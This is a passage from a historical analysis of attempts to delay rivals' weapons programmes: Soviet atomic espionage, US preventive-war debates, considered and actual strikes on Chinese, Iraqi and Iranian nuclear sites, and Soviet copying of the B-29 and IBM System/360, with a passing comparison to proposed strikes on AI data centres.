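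The Soviet Union learned of the British bomb project from an agent in London in the autumn of 1941, but it did little with the information. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that it was a trick to make his country waste money. The intelligence became much more valuable when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, went to Los Alamos in 1944. He told the Soviet Union that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which rules out the simplest bomb design. In June 1945 he supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans would soon test. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes how another source, Oscar Seborer, was identified.

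Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yuli Khariton, were under pressure to work quickly, so they decided to copy the American design. The best estimates are that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. Spying therefore saved roughly two or three years, much of it by helping the Soviets avoid dead ends, as the historian John Earl Haynes explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

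When the story came out in the 1990s, some former intelligence officers claimed most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) disputed this in *The Khariton version*, with good reason. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague had already calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium, so Soviet physicists could understand what the spies sent them.

The Soviet copy of the American bomb still took slightly longer to build than the original. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) attribute this to tacit knowledge. Soviet engineers had a drawing of the plutonium sphere, but they still had to work out how to run a reactor, extract plutonium from its fuel, shape the metal and cast explosives that would compress it evenly. In a newspaper summary, "Isn't it time we forgot about the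 atomic bomb?", they add that Britain's copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project and had a different design, even though British scientists had worked on the original bomb in person.

These two cases do not show how much of the delay came from missing skill and how much from having to build an industry. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an example that comes closer to separating these causes. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, with full access to Los Alamos's documents and American industry behind it. Its first two test devices failed. Inexperience was clearly part of the reason, but the designers were also trying new materials and methods, not simply copying.

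Lack of skill seems to have delayed the Soviets most in the factories. Holloway mentions enrichment troubles and a plutonium reactor that had to shut down for a year, but no comparable delay in the bomb's design. Kurchatov had the American description of the bomb and first promised one for 1947, which was two years too early. His error shows how easily someone with the documents can underestimate the rest of the work.

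### Secrecy and international control

Americans who expected a short lead often favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union. Bush and Conant feared that trying to keep the bomb secret would provoke an all-out Soviet effort to build one and eventually a catastrophic war. They wanted countries to exchange scientific information freely under an international body that could inspect every laboratory and factory. Stimson wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (September 1945) that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it would be a cooperative partner once it had the bomb. He proposed approaching Moscow directly, and accepted that the Soviet Union might then get the bomb a little sooner.

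The cabinet discussed his proposal on 21 September, but mostly argued about whether to give away the secret. OSTI cites polls from that month in which about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission, made almost all information about weapons and their production secret by default, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States.

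The act mostly hurt Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, by ending cooperation with it. The Soviet Union had received the design a year earlier. Groves's reasoning also gave a weak case for such strict secrecy. If complete blueprints would not have helped the Soviet Union within a decade, guarding them so closely achieved little. Secrecy makes more sense on a shorter estimate, when a lack of information might be what holds the rival back.

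In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first.

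This was the commitment problem again. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm without any assurance that the Soviet project had stopped. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively assumed in November 1945 that the United States would keep making explosive material for bombs during the talks. A long estimate of the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb probably made it easier to insist on the American sequence, since a delay of a year or two seemed to do little harm.

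A better offer would probably have failed too. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr's view that openness could have prevented an arms race, but ended it doubtful. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, because Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger. But Holloway notes that the two governments held no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, and he thinks a frank statement before the bomb was used might have reduced the mistrust.

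### The arguments for preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should use its monopoly while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept international control and be ready to fight if it refused. He expected the Soviet Union to give way. The threat could work only while one side had the bomb, so he thought waiting would leave the West to choose between a far worse war and submission. He later denied having held this view, but eventually admitted it.

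Groves reached a similar conclusion despite making the opposite forecast, that the Soviet Union would need up to 20 years to build a bomb. In a 1946 paper on the future army, he wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. But his forecast meant that nobody had to decide soon whether to act.

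The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) that support for preventive war was more common among American officers, officials and journalists than most historians had realised. The asset in his title is the American nuclear advantage, which shrank as the Soviet Union caught up. The argument for war became more urgent after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

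The government had already considered and rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a strategy paper that State and Defense Department officials completed in April 1950. The officials expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. But they doubted that an American attack would make the Soviet Union surrender, and they expected Soviet forces to respond by overrunning much of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, and that even a victory would leave a worse world to put in order. They did allow for striking first if a Soviet attack was under way or about to begin, which is preemption in the strict sense.

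NSC-68 recommended a massive military build-up instead. The American stockpile grew from about 200 warheads in 1949 to more than 30,000 in the mid-1960s, according to a review in American Scientist.

### Why the United States did not attack

For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to be confident of winning quickly. Carnegie Quarterly gives the stockpile as nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Fuchs had told Moscow how small it was. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to bring about surrender by itself or to seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe, from which the United States had withdrawn most of its troops.

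A limited strike on the Soviet bomb project was hardly possible. The United States knew of a few sites, but it had no agents in the country and did not know how far the project had progressed. The Allies could send nine men to sabotage the heavy-water plant at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway, because they knew where the critical equipment was. Using force to stop the Soviet project would have meant a general war that began with the destruction of cities.

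American analysts also saw little reason to hurry, because they thought a Soviet bomb was years away and Soviet leaders were unlikely to attack the West in the meantime. According to the July 1948 memorandum to Truman, the Soviet Union would have at most 50 bombs by 1955, and no more than 20 if the first came in 1953, so the United States would keep its lead after losing its monopoly. American leaders therefore expected power to shift slowly, and they expected any war to be very destructive. In Powell's model, this combination keeps the peace.

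The belief that there was time cannot fully explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. That belief ended in September 1949, and the United States still did not attack, although for several years afterwards it had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had very few. Support for preventive war grew in this period, so believing there was less time had some effect, but the military and moral objections were enough to prevent an attack.

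Soviet leaders could not be sure of this. They hinted from 1947 that they already had the bomb, then kept quiet about their real test. Gordin explains both as attempts to avoid an American strike, first by appearing to have a deterrent and later by hiding that they had only just begun to build one. According to Burr, they also wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its weapons programme. Truman ended the secrecy by announcing the test within a month of it taking place.

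### The hydrogen bomb decision

The announcement revived a wartime proposal to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and its advocates expected it to be perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Edward Teller, the physicist who had long promoted it, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wanted a crash programme.

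In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered a programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present unanimously opposed it, although they gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of them wanted the United States never to build it. They thought its main use would be to kill civilians on an enormous scale, and that the country could set an example of limits on war by not building it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They expected existing methods could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

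The committee argued that developing a hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The case for restraint therefore did not depend on the Soviet Union holding back too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. They worried about war, but also about the effect on allies and on Soviet confidence.

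Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later recalled that the president asked whether the Russians could do it and, when his advisers said yes, answered that the United States had no choice. Nobody yet knew how to make such a weapon work, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* in Physics Today. A few days later, Britain announced that Fuchs had confessed to spying. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), so it now seemed possible that the Soviet Union was ahead.

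Fuchs could not have given away the design that eventually worked, because American scientists did not find it until 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller and less advanced thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and one comparable to the American design in November 1955.

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union would not hold back from building a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had begun serious work on it by 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But that did not mean the United States had to move first. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it could have waited for evidence of Soviet progress and still caught up before the Soviet Union had a useful stockpile. The air sampling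 flights that detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949 make his argument plausible. Waiting would have carried some risk, but Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, not how long the United States would need to respond if it did.

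## Strikes on nuclear programmes: China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025

In the late 1940s the United States knew too little about the Soviet bomb project to attack it without starting a general war. By the early 1960s American spy planes and satellites could photograph nuclear plants deep inside China, so officials could consider bombing just a few buildings. They decided against it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

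After a strike like this, the rival still has most of its scientists and its reasons for wanting a bomb, so the strike's value depends heavily on how long the rival takes to rebuild. In the earlier worked example, an attack is worthwhile for the leader only if success delays the rival by more than four years. Estimates of the delay in the real cases range from a few months to many years.

### What American officials expected from a Chinese bomb

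Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first but began to withdraw its aid in 1959, before delivering the key parts of a plutonium plant or the sample bomb it had promised. When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, American analysts knew that China was working on a bomb but had only fragmentary evidence of its progress, as Burr and Richelson (2000) show in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a study of declassified documents.

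| Date | Who | When they expected the first test |
|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | CIA and other agencies | Most probably 1963 |
| February 1961 | Air force intelligence | Possibly late 1961 |
| April 1962 | CIA and other agencies | Early 1963 if everything went very well, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | CIA and other agencies | Early 1964 at the soonest, or later in 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties |
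| August 1964 | CIA and other agencies | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | CIA scientists | Within six to eight months, and possibly at any time |

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The December 1960 estimate was about a year too early, and the July 1963 range included the right date. The air force was wrong by almost three years. In their guide to the documents, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), Burr and Richelson attribute the air force's error to its intelligence branch's tendency to exaggerate what adversaries could do. The air force had correctly expected an early Soviet bomb.

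Kennedy worried more about the consequences of a Chinese bomb than about its exact date. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Other officials feared that China's neighbours would move closer to it, and that India and Japan would want bombs of their own. But during Kennedy's first two years in office, nobody in the government analysed in any depth what China could do with a few nuclear weapons.

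### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help, because it had quarrelled with China. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. W. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, wrote to him the next day that the two governments together could force China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

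In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed measures that might make China accept a test ban. These ranged from propaganda to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and included a blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan and conventional air raids. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic. He believed China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, and would probably retaliate if the United States acted alone. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in.

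In July, Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that it would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He would also have found it hard to defend plotting with the Americans against another communist state just after a Chinese delegation had broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow.

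American officials then considered acting without him. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on the Chinese programme. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their aircraft. He wanted better intelligence first, to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the CIA-sponsored invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two sides set up a group to study the idea. The Joint Chiefs finished their air plan in December, a few weeks after Kennedy's assassination. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested also studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

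Bundy wrote in 1988 that this was all "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents contradict him about the planning. Intent is harder to judge, and historians still disagree about whether Kennedy intended military action when he sent Harriman to Moscow. Kennedy's questions about the commandos suggest that he was attracted to the idea of a strike but far from ordering one.

### The State Department's case against a strike

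Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, was the first official to analyse the problem thoroughly. In a study of October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He therefore thought Chinese leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless their territory came under serious attack. As the National Security Archive notes, he saw the bomb's direct military value to China as a deterrent against such an attack. Johnson expected China to use the bomb to put political pressure on its neighbours, but thought the United States could counter this by reassuring them and keeping strong conventional forces in the region.

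In terms of Powell's model, Johnson was telling his superiors that the shift in power would be small, which would make its date matter much less.

In April, Johnson (1964) concluded in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* that an attack would at best put the Chinese plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. China would then rebuild, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions, since China would probably have put the new plants underground and strengthened its air defences. To stop the programme for longer, the United States would also have to destroy the research laboratories and probably kill the scientists. It could not identify the laboratories from aerial photographs, because laboratories need not look different from other buildings.

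Johnson also doubted that the Americans knew where all of China's nuclear facilities were. They had identified two production sites, at Baotou and Lanzhou, and suspected two other areas. If they missed a plant, China might test a bomb anyway, after the United States had already suffered the political consequences of attacking. Those consequences could be serious, because China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would see an unprovoked attack as aggression. An attack would also contradict American propaganda, in which the government had been telling Asian audiences since 1962 that a Chinese bomb would not matter very much.

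He did see advantages in a strike, which would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. He also accepted that if the United States was going to attack, it should do so early, because once China had a stockpile, the United States would have to destroy airfields and missile sites too. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option. But since he did not think the bomb was very dangerous, he did not believe any of this justified high military risks or great political damage.

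George Rathjens, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, criticised this analysis in December 1964. He thought Johnson had underestimated what even a few Chinese bombs could do, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. He also thought Johnson had given too little weight to how a strike would immediately affect other countries' nuclear plans. That concern was reasonable, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but a delay of four or five years in China's programme would have ended before then.

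### The August 1964 estimate and the September decision

In early August 1964 an American satellite photographed a 325-foot tower, bunkers and instrument sites at Lop Nor in western China. Analysts concluded that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months, which was almost exactly right. But the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, judged on balance that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, because it would not have enough material for one.

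They assumed that the bomb would use plutonium. The only production reactor they thought they had found was at Baotou, and they believed it had started no earlier than late 1963. A bomb would take at least 18 months after that, so it would be ready in mid-1965 at the earliest. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a bomb to test, and suggested that parts of the Chinese programme might be progressing at different speeds. They also considered whether China had a hidden reactor or had obtained material abroad.

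The plant at Baotou made nuclear fuel components. The analysts had apparently mistaken it for a plutonium reactor because it looked like a French reactor. China's test device used uranium from the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the estimate described as incomplete and behind schedule. American officials thought the Lanzhou building had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. But the plant had already produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January, and Chinese workers assembled the test device a week before the analysts issued their estimate.

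American analysts assumed China would use plutonium because every other nuclear power had used it in its first bomb. They had earlier let an assumption override the evidence about Soviet uranium, too. In China's case, Taiwan's intelligence service had reported that Lanzhou was active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed it.

Several people challenged the August estimate. Albert and Richard Latter, two scientific advisers, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, did not believe the Chinese would put up the tower unless they were about to test. He had also read agents' reports that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. By mid-September John McCone, the CIA's director, was telling NATO allies that China would test within 60 days.

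The officials deciding whether to attack therefore believed that a test might come very soon. Over lunch on 15 September, McCone told Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara why he wanted another spy plane to fly over the test site (McCone, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). The four agreed that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", though they left open an attack on the nuclear plants if fighting broke out for other reasons. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action. President Lyndon Johnson approved all this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

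Burr and Richelson think the president's wish to avoid a war with China mattered most. He was trying to keep China out of the conflict in Vietnam, and he was running for election as the candidate of peace. He may also have read the short summary of Robert Johnson's work that Rusk sent him in May.

On 15 October, in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (1964), the CIA revisited its estimate, and its scientists dropped their judgement that China lacked the material for a bomb. China tested one the next day. Radioactive debris then showed, to the Americans' surprise, that the bomb contained uranium.

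The mistake could have sent a strike to the wrong plant. One option Robert Johnson considered was sending Nationalist saboteurs to Baotou alone, which would have damaged a useful plant but not the one producing the bomb's uranium. Even an attack on Lanzhou might have come too late, because China was already making the bomb's first nuclear components by April 1964, when Johnson finished his paper.

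China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and did not become more aggressive in the way Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. That is too certain a claim about an attack that never happened, but the evidence supports Johnson's view that Chinese leaders would be cautious.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would build a bomb, using either plutonium made in the reactor or the highly enriched uranium that France was supplying as fuel. Iraq had fought Israel in several wars and had never signed an armistice with it, and Begin did not think Israel could rely on deterring Saddam Hussein.

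Begin also thought he had very little time. The Israelis expected the reactor to start running within months, and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Americans had worried about the same danger at Baotou, and in late 1963 they tried to send a spy plane with an infrared camera to find out whether the supposed reactor there was running. Begin also faced an election at the end of June and doubted that his opponents would order the raid if they won. His deadline came partly from the reactor's schedule and partly from Israeli politics, so it would have been the same even if Iraq had been many years from a bomb.

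Critics of the raid argue that the danger was smaller than Begin believed. The reactor was not well suited to making plutonium. If Iraq had produced it illegally, France would probably have stopped supplying the fuel the reactor needed to run.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that before the attack Iraq's nuclear effort lacked direction and the country had no real weapons programme. The attack prompted Saddam to start one in secret. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, he committed to increasing the number of scientists and the funding at Tuwaitha tenfold. *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the new programme was grossly inefficient, but that a decade after the attack Iraq was on the verge of being able to make nuclear weapons.

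The same research contains the best argument that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take the slower, harder route of enriching uranium with equipment that it largely had to develop itself. It still had no bomb in January 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked it after its invasion of Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for the 1981 raid because it had made his job easier. On this view, what happened should be compared with what would have happened if Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990 after running a French reactor for nine years.

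Supporters and critics disagree mainly about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. To take invented numbers, suppose the secret programme after the raid needed 12 years to produce a bomb. If Saddam would have made the same effort without the raid and could have built a bomb with the reactor in eight years, the raid delayed the bomb by four years. But if he would have let the programme drift and taken 20 years, the raid brought the bomb forward by eight. The raid's effect therefore depends on how it changed Saddam's effort as well as on the damage to the buildings. Saddam was already at war with Iran in 1981 and had other reasons to want a bomb, so he might well have started a weapons programme eventually. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence does not rule this out, but it makes it hard to assume that he would have started as soon or worked as hard.

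The raid also made Iraq's progress harder to see. International inspectors and French technicians had access to Osirak, but foreign governments learned the size of the secret programme only after the 1991 war. Under Debs and Monteiro's theory, hidden programmes like this one should cause the most trouble. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist, uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success makes the attacker less safe in the long term.

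### How long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran

Iran had spent two decades building plants to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate out the kind that fissions most easily. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to get to weapons grade. Israeli leaders said Iran could build a bomb within months or a year. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one.

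Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting ended two days later, and officials immediately disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed the nuclear programme.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | The programme was set back by a few months |
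| 25 June | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons was set back by many years |
| Late June | Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
| 2 July | Pentagon | The programme was set back by one to two years, probably closer to two |

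The last of these comes from TRT World's *Pentagon says US air strikes 'degraded' Iran's nuclear programme*. Some of the estimates are compatible, because the officials were predicting different events. Iran could restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to replace the plants it had lost. Gordin found the same confusion in early forecasts of the Soviet bomb. President Donald Trump's appointees also had a reason to favour the longer estimates, because he had announced that the sites were obliterated. The Defense Intelligence Agency had less reason to exaggerate, but it wrote its assessment within days of the attack and had low confidence in it.

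Later evidence confirms that the physical damage was severe. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* examines how the strikes affected each step of making a bomb. Israeli and American strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow. They also destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, and its main plant for turning enriched uranium into metal. But Iran may be able to salvage some of its almost 4,000 other centrifuges, which were less vulnerable to the blasts because they were not running. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists, but Iran has probably trained many more.

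How quickly Iran could make a bomb depends mostly on its enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that much of it has been deep under the bombed Isfahan complex since June 2025. With further enrichment it would be enough for nine or ten bombs. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that recovering it would take weeks or months with special machinery. American intelligence agencies watch the site and are highly confident that they would detect an attempt to recover it. But Iran may have moved some of the uranium before or during the strikes, and inspectors have not been able to check because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025.

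The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. By 7 August, the campaign had lasted five months and Iran might still have the material for up to ten bombs, Ynetnews reported in *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Experts told its Hebrew edition, ynet, that Iran could make a bomb in less than a year (*חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני*, 2026).

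In late October Grossi told the United Nations Security Council that he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This makes the shortest estimates from June 2025 look too short for the damaged plants, but it is much weaker evidence about work elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb. In Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than 40 years, says that Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs and most, if not all, of the equipment. He is not certain that the damage will delay Iran by more than "another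 two or three years".

Asculai's estimate and the estimate of less than a year can both be right. A country needs far less to dig up its existing uranium and build one crude bomb than to rebuild an industry. Destroying the industry may therefore delay a large arsenal by years but hardly delay the first bomb.

### Why a few cases cannot settle whether strikes work

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) used statistical analysis to compare cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with cases in which no state did. They included plans that leaders dropped, which gave them more cases, since actual attacks are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the other state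 before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests were far apart. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states use or consider force when they feel especially threatened by a particular country's getting the bomb.

Those results describe China, Iraq and Iran fairly well, but they do not show whether attacks delay a bomb. They also show why simply comparing bombed programmes with unbombed ones would mislead. Attackers choose hostile states whose leaders may be unusually determined to get a bomb. If such a state works harder on a bomb after an attack, the attack may have caused this, or its leaders may have intended to do so anyway. Attackers also prefer targets they think they can destroy, which would make strikes look more effective than they would be against a well-hidden programme.

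Later wars make it hard to measure how long the strikes on Iraq and Iran delayed their programmes. The coalition's attack in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme before it was clear when it would have produced a bomb. In Iran, the second campaign began less than a year after the first, so nobody will find out whether the Pentagon was right to estimate a delay of one to two years. Nobody struck China's programme, so the only evidence there is Johnson's forecast of what a strike would have achieved.

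Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that strikes may halt a programme for a time but can drive it underground, and that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. Syria had few such capabilities, which may be why the outcome was so different from Iraq's. But Syria had also depended on North Korean help, and it fell into civil war four years after the strike. With so few attacks to compare, these and other explanations are hard to separate, and the cases are an even weaker guide to proposed strikes on AI data centres.

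The most useful evidence would be records of what a government decided before and after an attack. Braut-Hegghammer's argument relied on Iraqi sources that became available decades after the raid. No comparable records are available for Iran, and without inspections foreign governments cannot be sure where its uranium is.

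## Soviet copying of Western computers, and the American response

To slow Soviet programmes without bombing them, the United States refused to sell the Soviet Union machines it needed, expelled some of its spies and fed others faulty goods. By the early 1980s, some American officials believed that Soviet research depended largely on copying the West. The Soviets copied a great deal, but with very uneven results, and their computers stayed years behind Western ones even while their spies were succeeding.

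### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the Second World War, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets used one aircraft to train pilots, took the second apart, and left the third intact for comparison.

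Soviet engineers had the aircraft, but their factories could not yet make all its parts. According to Warfare History Network, the engineers found alloys that Soviet industry had to learn to produce, and they converted the thickness of the aluminium from imperial to metric measurements. They replaced the American machine guns with Soviet cannon, which had a longer range, and used a Soviet engine. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, the engine's cylinders resembled those of an American engine that the Soviet Union already made under licence.

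The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the work began. At an air show that year, a passenger version flew past along with the bombers, a sign to Western observers that the Soviets were building their own aircraft and not just flying the captured B-29s. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. The B-29 entered service in 1944 and the Tu-4 in 1949, a replication time of about five years. The Americans were already developing jet bombers to replace the B-29, but even a dated copy was valuable because it could carry an atomic bomb.

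### Cloning the IBM System/360

IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964 and delivered the first machines the next year. It was a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same instructions, so a customer could move to a larger model without rewriting its programs. Soviet computers came in several incompatible lines. In 1966 Soviet economists proposed a single compatible series, and the planners chose IBM's design for it. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected, preferring to build on a Soviet machine such as the BESM. In December 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies signed a treaty to develop the new series together, called the Unified System, or ES.

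The main attraction was software. A computer that executed IBM's instructions could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. IBM's published manuals set out what each instruction had to do, so the engineers could use any circuits that gave the same results instead of reproducing IBM's part by part. They used small integrated circuits modelled on a family from Texas Instruments.

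Manufacturing was harder. The ES countries had to make these circuits reliably in large numbers, along with the memory, printers, tape drives and disk drives for working installations. Small decisions could cause lasting problems. Eastern European factories spaced the pins on their chips 2.5 millimetres apart, while the Western standard was a tenth of an inch, or 2.54 millimetres. On a chip with 20 pins on each side, the difference adds up to about three-quarters of a millimetre. Eastern chips therefore did not fit Western equipment, so they could not be sold outside the bloc and the machinery for testing them was more expensive.

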